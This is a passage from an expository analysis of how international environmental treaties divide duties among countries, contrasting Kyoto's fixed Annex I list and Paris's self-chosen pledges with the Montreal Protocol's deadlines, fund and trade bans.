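Hofmann and colleagues tested the uniform rule in a more realistic setting, at one-day conferences they organized in 2018 and 2019 with Model United Nations societies, whose student members act as diplomats, at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. Each conference had two committees, each with ten students representing the same ten parties, including the United States, China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. One committee set a nonbinding global goal and let each country choose its own binding cut. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Neither negotiated a tailored package, so the experiment compares a uniform rule only with separate pledges.

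Averaged over the three target years, emissions fell by about 20 percent in the committees that negotiated a price and about 5 percent in those that relied on pledges. With only six conferences, that overall difference was not statistically significant, although the difference for 2050 was. For 2030, both kinds of committee allowed emissions to rise by about 8 percent.

The organizers had expected fewer countries to accept a binding price than a pledge of their own choosing, but 93 percent voted for the price resolutions and 80 percent for the pledge resolutions. Students playing Russia and Saudi Arabia, and sometimes the United States, offered their votes in return for a lower price. Hofmann and colleagues think the other countries would probably have adopted much higher prices without them, especially for 2030. This bargaining partly explains both the high participation and the weak early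 targets, because the reluctant countries signed after getting the minimum price lowered.

Agreement on the uniform price may also have depended on the hope of side payments. Students representing India, South Africa and, less often, China objected to paying the same price as rich countries. The rules reserved compensation for a later conference on a fund for poorer countries, but the students discussed the fund anyway, and the prospect of money from it helped persuade developing countries to accept the price.

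Equal duties also held some countries back. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia cut more when they chose their own targets. Average national results ranged from a cut of almost 55 percent to an increase of 33 percent under separate pledges, while every country's average cut was between 12 and 22 percent under the common price. Some delegates in the price committees, including the European Union's and Japan's, offered to go beyond the minimum, but the experiment did not count those offers. A treaty with a uniform floor could let willing parties add further commitments, which would recover some of the lost ambition.

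### One formula with unequal shares

A treaty could set unequal duties and still negotiate a single number if the parties first agreed on a formula for dividing any total unequally, and then negotiated only the total. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm studied arrangements of this general kind in two experiments, one on burden-sharing rules (2014) and one on rule-based contributions by players with unequal endowments (2018). Schmidt and Ockenfels cite both as evidence that minimum contributions can promote cooperation among players whose payoffs differ. That finding is encouraging for formulas, but it does not show whether an unequal formula works better than an equal one.

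Given the payoffs in the Munich game, a formula that fixes each player's share could work in principle. Suppose A must supply 30 percent of any total, B 20 percent, and C and D 25 percent each. The players then propose only the total, and the lowest proposal binds them all. A contributes 0.30 of each extra point in the total and gets back 0.40. The other three gain even more, so all four want a total of at least 300. At 300 they contribute 90, 60, 75 and 75 points. Self-interested players would reach the same total as under an equal minimum, and the talks could not fail, because the lowest proposal would still take effect. The total is high because each player's duty rises with everyone else's, which does not require equal duties.

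The hard part becomes agreeing on each country's share. Weitzman considered an emissions scheme in which countries would first agree on formulas for dividing a global cap and then vote on the cap. He expected the first stage to fail for the same reasons as ordinary quota talks, because each country would have to negotiate its own coefficients with all the others.

Two parties have much less to settle, because a single ratio fixes both shares. In the two-party model, A and B would propose the same level at a ratio of two to one, but they would still disagree about the ratio. Under the lowest-proposal rule, A would do best if it did about 1.6 units for each unit B did, while B would do best if A did about 2.5. But both have a reason to accept some inequality. Even at A's preferred ratio, A would gain 9.5 and B 2.6, compared with 7.5 and 1 when equal duties are set at B's preferred level.

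### From four players to two rivals

Some of the arguments against tailoring are weaker when only two parties negotiate. They have to agree on two numbers instead of four or 190, and each needs the consent of only one other party. Weitzman himself quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot.

The incentive to accept a strict uniform rule also weakens when fewer parties are bound. In the example of ten countries, each paid $5 to cut a ton and received $10. With only two countries, each would still pay $5 but receive $2, so both would refuse. A self-interested party has reason to accept a common rule only if its gain from one unit of restraint, multiplied by the number of parties bound, exceeds what that unit costs it.

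The Munich game shows the same effect. If only two of the four players joined the talks, Schmidt and Ockenfels's theory predicts a uniform minimum of zero for five of the six possible pairs. In one of these pairs, A and C, A would get back only 48 points if each contributed 60. A tailored deal could still help both. If A gave 40 and C gave 80, A would get back 48 and C 96. A tailored deal could also help B and C, but in the other three failing pairs no deal would leave both players better off. These predictions assume self-interested players, and real participants often contributed more than self-interest required. Still, the predictions suggest that a result from groups of four may overstate what a uniform rule can do for a pair.

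When an agreement needs both of two rivals, the more willing one cannot form a club without the other. In the experiment, a player who left the talks could still benefit from what the remaining three agreed. But if one of two rivals leaves, no agreement remains, so neither is tempted to let the other do the work.

The players in the Munich experiment were also strangers, paid according to their own results and placed in new groups each round, so none had a reason to fear another player's gains. Rivals do have that reason, which may make equal duties more appealing to them in a way the experiment did not test.

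Harstad's model is the closest match to two rivals because it has only two parties. It gives a reason for caution about tailored duties, since even two parties can cause harmful delay if each can gain by hiding how much it wants a deal. Military rivals often have more to hide than the neighboring regions in his example, and fewer ways to check what the other side tells them.

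## Dividing parties by a fixed list: the Kyoto Protocol

The governments that negotiated the climate treaties sorted countries into two groups and set emission targets for only one of them. This made a binding agreement possible in 1997, but it left China without a target, and Chinese emissions overtook American ones ten years later.

### From Annex I to national targets

The 1992 climate convention gives every party some general duties, such as publishing an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. Its Annex I lists the countries that were to do more: the OECD's members at the time, which were mostly rich market economies, and the former Soviet-bloc states moving to market economies. These countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Some of them also agreed to help developing countries with money and technology.

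Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012) write in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* that negotiators meant the list to be temporary. But the convention has no rule that adds a country once its income or emissions reach a certain level. The paper quotes Joyeeta Gupta, a climate policy scholar, who called the division "amateurish" because it had no clear criteria.

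In 1995 the parties met in Berlin and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the Annex I countries by 1997. Developing countries refused binding commitments of their own. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that rich countries had caused the problem, and that poor ones had less money to spend on it and needed to put development first. The resulting Berlin Mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries in that round of talks. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996), governments also agreed to consider a proposal from small island states that industrialized countries cut emissions by 20 percent by 2005.

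The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set much weaker targets. Its Annex B, which lists mostly the same countries as Annex I, limits each country's average yearly emissions of six greenhouse gases from 2008 to 2012. For most countries, the limit is a percentage change from 1990 levels.

| Party | Kyoto target for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 8 percent below 1990 |
| United States | 7 percent below |
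| Japan, Canada | 6 percent below |
| Russia, Ukraine | No change |
| Australia | 8 percent above |
| Iceland | 10 percent above |
| Annex B countries together | About 5 percent below |
| China, India and other developing countries | No target |

Kyoto therefore differentiated between countries in two ways. Its list determined which countries had targets, and the parties negotiated how strict each target was without using a formula. Russia and Ukraine were allowed to return to their 1990 levels, even though their emissions had dropped steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry. They received far more emission allowances than they needed, and the protocol let them sell the surplus, which critics called "hot air".

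### The American objection

On July 25, 1997, five months before Kyoto, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, *S. Res. 98* (1997). The resolution opposed signing any agreement with new commitments for Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" in the same compliance period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

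The resolution did not call for equal duties. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd asked whether the Senate was insisting on identical emission levels and answered, "Certainly not." He wanted limits to depend on a country's level of development and said the first commitments could be modest. John Kerry, who voted for the resolution, thought that "the same compliance period" allowed a developing country several more years if it was making a good-faith effort.

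Byrd insisted that China and other large emitters make binding commitments from the start. The State Department had proposed to negotiate developing countries' limits after Kyoto, and he called a promise to negotiate later "simply unacceptable". But Hagel argued that scientists had not established that global warming was a problem, and Kerry observed that some of the resolution's cosponsors did not want any treaty. A modest Chinese target might have satisfied Byrd, but probably not everyone who voted with him.

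At Kyoto the American delegation accepted a 7 percent emissions cut (Congressional Record, 1998) without any commitment from China. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators, quoted in Rajamani's *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime* (2013). He objected that the protocol exempted 80 percent of the world, including "major population centers such as China and India", and that it would damage the American economy. These objections matched the Senate's two conditions, and he cited its vote.

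After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It required ratification by Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol came into force in February 2005.

### China's case for having no target

China based its case on past emissions, emissions per person and the need to develop. Castro quotes a 2011 joint submission to the climate talks in which China, India and three other Asian countries asked developed countries to make deep, binding cuts that "reflect their historical and current responsibility for global emissions". Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so past emissions still contribute to warming. Rajamani reports that the United States produced about 20 percent of the world's annual emissions when she wrote, but 30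 percent of the world's emissions over the twentieth century.

China's National Climate Change Programme of 2007 put the country's carbon dioxide emissions per person in 2004 at 87 percent of the world average and 33 percent of the OECD level. The gap with richer countries remained large even after China became the biggest emitter. In Castro and colleagues' data for 2007, China emitted about 6.5 billion tons and the United States 5.8 billion. With populations of roughly 1.3 billion and 300 million, that is about 5 tons per person in China and 19 in the United States.

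China could support its case on development by citing Article 4(7) of the convention, which calls economic development and the eradication of poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

Byrd answered that "the time for pointing fingers is over", because no treaty could work if large developing countries kept building coal-fired plants without limits. He also pointed out that refitting a dirty plant costs more than building a clean one. Both sides could be right, since Byrd was addressing what would limit warming and China was addressing who should pay. But China's arguments support a lighter duty more clearly than no duty. Low emissions per person, for example, could justify a limit that allows for growth. The argument from low emissions has also weakened, as China's emissions per person passed the European Union's in 2013.

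### Compliance, emissions and leakage

All 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto with a target complied with it, according to the final data examined in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with emission units from elsewhere, which the protocol permitted. Together the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tons a year, but hot air accounted for an estimated 2.2 billion of this.

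The compliance record also leaves out two countries that would have struggled to meet their targets. The United States never joined, and Canada withdrew in 2011. According to Rajamani, Canada's stated reasons were that compliance would cost $14 billion and that a treaty covering neither American nor Chinese emissions would not work. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but Canada avoided this penalty by leaving.

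Compliance does not show how much the targets affected emissions, since some countries would have met them anyway. Governments that accepted targets may also have already been planning to cut emissions. To account for this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court as a proxy for a government's general willingness to join treaties. They assumed that membership had no effect of its own on emissions. Using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from making everything the country consumes, including imports.

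This suggests that production moved to countries without targets, an effect known as leakage. In a second study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr examined trade between pairs of countries and estimated that Kyoto commitments raised the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent. China's exports grew rapidly in the same years, after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so the treaty's share of the change is difficult to isolate.

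Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced even the domestic emissions of the major countries with targets. They compared countries that had targets with weighted combinations of countries that did not. Estimates of the reduction in domestic emissions therefore range from almost nothing to about 7 percent, and the effect on global emissions may have been close to zero.

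Senators had expected leakage. Hagel cited a draft study for the Department of Energy on six heavy industries, including steel, aluminum and cement. The study concluded that the policy would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. The later estimates support the direction of that forecast but do not show that nearly all the affected output moved.

### Why graduation failed

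In the 1997 debate, Hagel said that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015. China did so in 2007, before Kyoto's first target period began.

By then the list no longer matched income either. According to Castro and colleagues, income per person in 2007, adjusted for prices, ranged from $6,830 to $107,549 in Annex I and from $280 to $78,851 outside it. Ukraine, the poorest country in Annex I, had an emissions target, while Qatar, the richest outside it, had none.

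In 1998 Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to accept targets, but other developing countries blocked them because they feared setting a precedent. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, explain that Argentina wanted only a voluntary target, but neither the UN climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol had a procedure for a developing country to adopt one. Argentina would have had to join Annex I, which might have affected its development aid.

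Changing Kyoto's list of targets also required ratification by three-quarters of the parties. In 2006 the parties agreed to add Belarus, which had asked for a target, but too few ratified the amendment for it to apply in the first period. The few countries that did move into Annex I were special cases. Malta and Cyprus joined in 2010 and 2013, after becoming members of the European Union.

Developed countries proposed several tests for graduation before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. Rajamani lists them:

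- Australia, Japan and Turkey suggested sorting countries by income per person.
- Japan also suggested OECD membership and share of world emissions.
- The United States suggested total emissions and level of development.
- Canada added population growth and the cost of cutting emissions, among other criteria.

Most of these proposals exempted the poorest countries, but the Group of 77, which represents developing countries and often negotiates alongside China, declared its "firm rejection" of any attempt to differentiate among them.

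Part of the reason was tactical, since developing countries had more bargaining power as a bloc. But they also disagreed with rich countries about the basis for the list. If countries were on it because they could afford to act, then a country that became rich should join. The Group of 77 held that the list also reflected historical responsibility, and a country can become rich much faster than its share of past emissions grows. The convention never settled which reading was right, so the parties had no agreed test for when a country should take on heavier duties. Because they decided by consensus, the countries with lighter duties could block any test that would have increased theirs.

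### Whether the list itself divided negotiators

Rich and poor countries would have disagreed about climate policy without any list. Castro and colleagues tried to measure whether the list made the division worse. They suggested three ways it could:

- Delegates who meet mainly within their own group may come to think alike.
- Groups that settle their positions separately may arrive at the joint talks further apart, as parties do after primary elections.
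- Countries that share an exemption have a common interest in defending it.

To test for an effect, they used published summaries of about 90 days of talks between December 2007 and December 2009. They counted how often each of 173 countries and coalitions openly supported statements by nine of the most active participants. They then checked whether being in Annex I still made a difference after controlling for characteristics such as income, emissions and vulnerability to climate change.

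Being on the Annex I list made a significant difference to how often a country supported the statements of seven of the nine parties, but not those of the United States or Saudi Arabia. Annex I countries supported Russia's statements about 4 percentage points more often than other countries did, and the European Union's 0.6 points more often. They supported China's and India's about half a point less often. Most of these differences are small in absolute terms, but the average participant supported less than 1 percent of any party's statements.

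A stricter test compared only Annex I and non-Annex I countries with similar characteristics. The estimated effects were generally larger, but many were no longer statistically significant, including those for China, the United States and the European Union. Only about 39 participants had suitable counterparts, seven or eight of them in Annex I. The strongest result, support for Russia, may partly reflect interests that former Soviet-bloc countries shared for other reasons, such as their surplus allowances. The summaries also cover only open meetings, and much of the bargaining took place in private. Castro and colleagues concluded that the list had consequences, though not disastrous ones.

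Castro and Kammerer used a longer record, from 1995 to 2013, to investigate why the groups held together. They reasoned that if countries were defending an exemption, the division should be sharpest when the talks turned to emission cuts. If countries had instead developed a common identity, cooperation within each group should have built on itself over time. The evidence better supported the first explanation. Cooperation was also stronger among the very diverse developing countries than among the more similar Annex I countries, which is hard to explain by similarity alone.

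The cause of the division matters for treaty design. Castro and colleagues had suggested that if exemptions were driving it, automatic graduation rules or exemptions based on a country's characteristics, instead of a list of names, could reduce it. A government would then have less reason to defend another country's exemption, because the loss of that exemption would set no precedent for other countries.

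### Unequal duties or a frozen list

Some of Kyoto's problems would probably arise in any treaty with unequal duties. Leakage can occur wherever one country's producers face higher costs than their competitors abroad, even if both countries have targets. It was likely to be worse under Kyoto because developing countries had no limit. The hot air came from bargaining over individual targets without a common formula, not from the division into two classes, since Russia and Ukraine were on the list.

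The fixed list also kept China in the group with lighter duties as its emissions grew, left countries such as Argentina no easy way to volunteer for heavier ones, and gave more than a hundred governments a shared exemption to defend. A treaty could avoid much of this trouble and still give its parties very different duties.

The United States had several reasons for refusing. Byrd objected to China having no duty, though not to its having a lighter one. The Senate also objected to the cost of the American target, which a Chinese target would not have reduced. Better drafting alone could not have produced a Chinese target in 1997, because China had refused every binding obligation. A rule that would bind China once it reached some level of income or emissions was a possible compromise, but it would not have met Byrd's demand for commitments from the start.

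Evidence from other environmental treaties also suggests that unequal duties alone are not to blame for Kyoto's record. Castro found that governments ratified agreements with different categories of parties 2.4 to 4.4 years sooner, on average, than those without, although the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. Compliance with these agreements also tended to be better. They seemed to do somewhat less to solve the problems they addressed, but this evidence was weak. These findings are all correlations, and negotiators may choose unequal duties for problems that differ in other ways.

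### Self-chosen pledges under the Paris Agreement

Governments abandoned the fixed list in stages. Under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political deal with no formal legal standing, developed countries submitted targets and developing countries submitted "actions", with each country choosing its own. Rajamani counts 141 countries that associated themselves with the accord. Those that made pledges produced 87 percent of global emissions, but the pledges fell well short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C.

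Kyoto's targets meanwhile covered a shrinking share of global emissions. Japan, Russia and Canada refused to take new targets after 2012, and Rajamani expected a second commitment period to cover only 11 to 15 percent of them. At the 2011 conference in Durban, the European Union agreed to a second period in return for talks on a new agreement "applicable to all".

French and Rajamani, writing before those talks ended, said that differential treatment had peaked with Kyoto. They accepted that a less contested model might attract more countries, but objected that unequal duties were also meant to make the treaty fair.

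In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced their intended contributions. The United States planned to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, while China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Each government had chosen its own commitment, and the two differed in size, timing and kind. The announcement also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and the Paris Agreement repeated them a year later.

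The Paris Agreement has no list of countries with targets. Every party must prepare a pledge and submit a new one every five years, and it decides what the pledge contains. Voigt and Ferreira (2016), in *‘Dynamic Differentiation’*, explain that the agreement still differentiates, but in other ways. One is by subject:

- **Emission cuts.** Developed countries should set absolute targets for their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move toward such targets over time.
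- **Finance.** Developed countries must provide money, while others may do so voluntarily.
- **Reporting.** All parties follow a common system, with flexibility for developing countries that lack the capacity to comply fully.

The agreement also differentiates over time. Each new pledge should go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". This avoids the graduation problem, because a country can take on more without changing class or setting a precedent for others. Voigt and Ferreira, who had negotiated for Norway and Brazil, argue that the phrase obliges each government to do what its responsibility and capabilities allow. But no international body can reject a pledge as too weak, so each government largely judges for itself whether its pledge is strong enough.

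Paris gained participation that Kyoto never had, with nearly every country joining, including the United States and China. Because the pledged cuts were not legally binding, the Obama administration could join without a Senate vote. In return, governments gave up internationally negotiated targets and penalties for missing them. The pledges remain too weak to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C even if countries carried out their pledges in full.

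The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the agreement lets each country choose its own obligations. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he complained that China could increase its emissions for another 13 years while the United States could not.

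## Later deadlines and payment: the Montreal Protocol

Kyoto gave developing countries no targets and no date for accepting any. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave them the same targets as rich countries and ten more years to meet them. From 1990, rich countries also paid much of the cost. According to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's 198 parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances by 2026.

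### One target and two deadlines

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Governments agreed in Montreal to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998.

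Later meetings turned this cut into a ban. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), developed countries had to stop by the end of 1995, with a few exceptions, and developing countries by 2010. The gap is more than ten years because the 2010 deadline was set ten years after developed countries' original deadline of 2000, which they later moved forward only for themselves.

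Under the original test, as described in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for the longer deadline if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Countries that qualify are known as Article 5 parties. The threshold was far above what most of them used. The OECD's figures for 1986 work out at about 1.5 kilograms per person in the United States, 0.04 in China and 0.003 in India.

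The same 0.3 kilograms per person was also the most that an Article 5 party could use each year during the grace period. For China, with 1.1 billion people, that allowed 330,000 tons a year, seven times what it used in 1986 and almost as much as the United States used. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the treaty. The grace period made joining easier, but it could also have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

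A fixed deadline solved the graduation problem that defeated Kyoto. China came under the CFC ban in 2010 while keeping its status as a developing country, without a new negotiation or a new test of how rich it had become.

### What brought in China and India

The 1987 text promised developing countries only that others would "facilitate" access to substitutes and financial help. China and India, with over a third of the world's population, stayed out. The OECD found that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, even though the treaty already included the grace period and trade bans against non-members.

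Chinese ministries disagreed about joining, according to officials interviewed for Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The chemical ministry feared for newly built CFC plants, and the State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because China could not otherwise export refrigerators containing CFCs to the treaty's members. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid, and in 1989 China proposed an international fund.

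India had less to gain. Pfluger reports that two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone regulate. Officials held that rich countries had caused the damage and should repair it. They also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes that India could not make, and wanted the treaty to require technology transfer.

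In London in June 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of replacing the chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and added $80 million to cover China and India. India had sought $1 billion, according to The Hindu. India also got a promise that technology would be transferred under "fair and most favourable conditions", but the transfer was not compulsory. China announced that it would seek to join the protocol, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, followed a day later. China ratified in 1991 and India in 1992.

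Neither China nor India would have joined without the money. China also had other reasons, including exports, prestige and its environment agency's wish for a larger role. Pfluger concludes that India joined, despite opposition from most of the groups affected, because this was the best way to get the payments and avoid trade sanctions.

The treaty also addresses the worry that one side will pay or act and the other will not. The Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 5* ties developing countries' performance to the delivery of money and technology. A party that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the Fund's Executive Committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

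Donors gained more control after the Fund changed how it paid. At first it financed individual projects, and China missed its own reduction goals for 1996. The Fund then began to finance whole industries, such as halon production, a year at a time, and released money only if China met that year's target. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* found the second method far more effective because it closed major loopholes. China met its first binding limit on CFCs, a freeze in 1999.

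### Trade bans on non-members

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose its supply at once, while a member could phase the chemicals out over many years.

The treaty also allowed for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 its technical panel advised against such a ban, because customs officers could not detect traces of CFCs on the goods or could do so only at great expense.

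The bans mattered most to exporters. Before it joined in 1992, South Korea was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed, and the estimated cost of switching was much higher than the money it expected from the Fund. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the possible restrictions threatened sales in its main markets.

According to the OECD, China and India joined because of the money, and the trade bans then made joining the best choice for practically everyone else. Each new member shrank the market open to those outside. The OECD adds that the two incentives worked together, so their effects can't be separated exactly. But the order is informative, because the threat of trade bans had existed since 1987 and had not been enough on its own to get the two largest developing countries to join.

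### The bill and the results

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that donors had pledged $5.1 billion by 2025 and that the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It credits its work with ending about 510,000 tons of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Dialogue Earth reports that Chinese companies received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total at the time.

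Developing countries used the extra time. Between 1986 and 1994, use of the main CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) rose by 95 percent in China and 193 percent in India. It fell by 88 percent in the European Union and to zero in the United States. Developing countries have since phased out CFCs and halons completely, apart from illegal production.

The grace period had a drawback for some of the countries that received it. While rich countries switched away from CFCs, poorer ones could still import used refrigerators and other equipment that needed them. In 1997 African governments asked for export controls because this trade prolonged their dependence on obsolete technology. By then, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved national plans had committed to finishing their phase-out before 2010.

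Payment can be disputed every three years, when the parties set the Fund's next budget. The Multilateral Fund lists the previous budget as $965 million, which the United States had repeatedly called too high, according to the campaign group EIA. For 2027–2029, a technical panel estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Ozone Secretariat called the $695 million adequate, but it is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. Because developing countries' duties depend on the money, a large shortfall would give them a legal argument for delay.

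### Four timetables under the Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs too. They divided developed countries into two groups and developing countries into another two. The table gives each group's limits on consumption as a percentage of its baseline.

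| Group | Baseline years | Limits, with the year each one starts |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 90% (2019), 60% (2024), 30% (2029), 20% (2034), 15% (2036) |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 95% (2020), 65% (2025), 30% (2029), 20% (2034), 15% (2036) |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 100% (2024), 90% (2029), 70% (2035), 50% (2040), 20% (2045) |
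| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 100% (2028), 90% (2032), 80% (2037), 70% (2042), 15% (2047) |

The later baselines give developing countries larger allowances as well as more time. A country whose HFC use is growing gets a higher baseline if the baseline years come later, and it has a reason to buy more HFCs during those years. Each baseline also includes an allowance for an older class of refrigerants, which is larger for developing countries. The final limits are similar as percentages of the baseline, so they allow different amounts per person. Very hot countries can claim a further exemption for some equipment.

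Dividing countries into finer classes let China and India, which had bargained together since the 1980s, accept different dates. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 parties have ratified the amendment and almost all have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. India's group does not face a limit until 2028, so its schedule is still untested.

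In September 2022 the United States Senate voted 96 to 0 to have the administration propose removing China from the treaty's category of developing countries. It then approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. China remains in the category. A similar complaint in 1997 had helped keep the United States out of Kyoto, but this time China already had a binding schedule and American makers of substitutes supported the amendment.

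### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

After 2010 China was under the same CFC ban as everyone else. The first serious breach came soon afterwards and involved CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam.

Stephen Montzka of the American weather and ocean agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

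Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019. They combined readings from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with wind models to work out where polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. No station was well placed to locate the rest. The rise suggested new production, because it was too large to be easily explained by leaks from old foam.

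EIA investigators had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed illegal plants, and the treaty's members asked their expert panels to investigate. By 2019 world CFC-11 emissions had returned to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China had also fallen back.

The breach is weak evidence against unequal duties, because the duties were equal by then and the culprits seem to have been companies evading Chinese law. It does show that cheating can still be profitable after a country has been paid to complete a phase-out. Scientists detected the emissions without China's permission because the gas drifts across borders and does not occur naturally, but several years passed before anyone published the evidence.

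Detecting a problem also does not guarantee that it will be fixed. Measured emissions of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas, remain well above what countries report. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### Why Montreal did better than Kyoto

The two treaties dealt with very different problems, and Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the main difference was what the United States stood to gain. The Reagan administration's economists found that the benefits of controlling CFCs far exceeded the costs, and officials forecast more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 if the ozone layer kept thinning. The United States would have gained from the cuts even if it had made them alone. Influential studies of Kyoto found that the country would lose even if every party complied.

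The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988, even though the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and neither China nor India had joined. So when the Senate insisted in 1997 that developing countries act in the same period as developed ones, it was not applying a fixed principle. Senators had accepted lighter duties for others when the treaty's benefits to the United States clearly exceeded its costs. But American self-interest cannot explain why China and India joined, since both refused until they were paid.

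In 1987 American companies argued that no acceptable alternatives to CFCs existed, but many later switched faster and at lower cost than industry had predicted, and some saved money. This was partly due to chemistry and partly due to regulation. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market within five years with the right incentives.

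Under the same treaty, a grace period and a fund were not enough to get China to quickly ratify controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide for which substitutes were harder to find. Members agreed to an amendment controlling it in 1992, but China had still not ratified the amendment when Zhao and Ortolano wrote about a decade later. China's agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly objected that alternatives might not suit Chinese farms. China needed aid to test the alternatives but could not get most of that aid without ratifying.

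The small number of CFC factories also helped. In 1989 China had twelve and India four, so a government could control thousands of users by closing a handful of plants. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stressed that climate change results from a much broader set of activities and takes far more measures to address. This difference also affects what payment can achieve. The Fund's total payments since 1991 equal about two weeks of the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised for climate action in poorer ones.

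Negotiators can choose to include trade bans in a treaty, but these also work better for some problems than for others. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs. Governments also tried to cover goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and gave up. Most of the carbon in trade presents the same difficulty, because it was emitted when a factory made the steel or cement.

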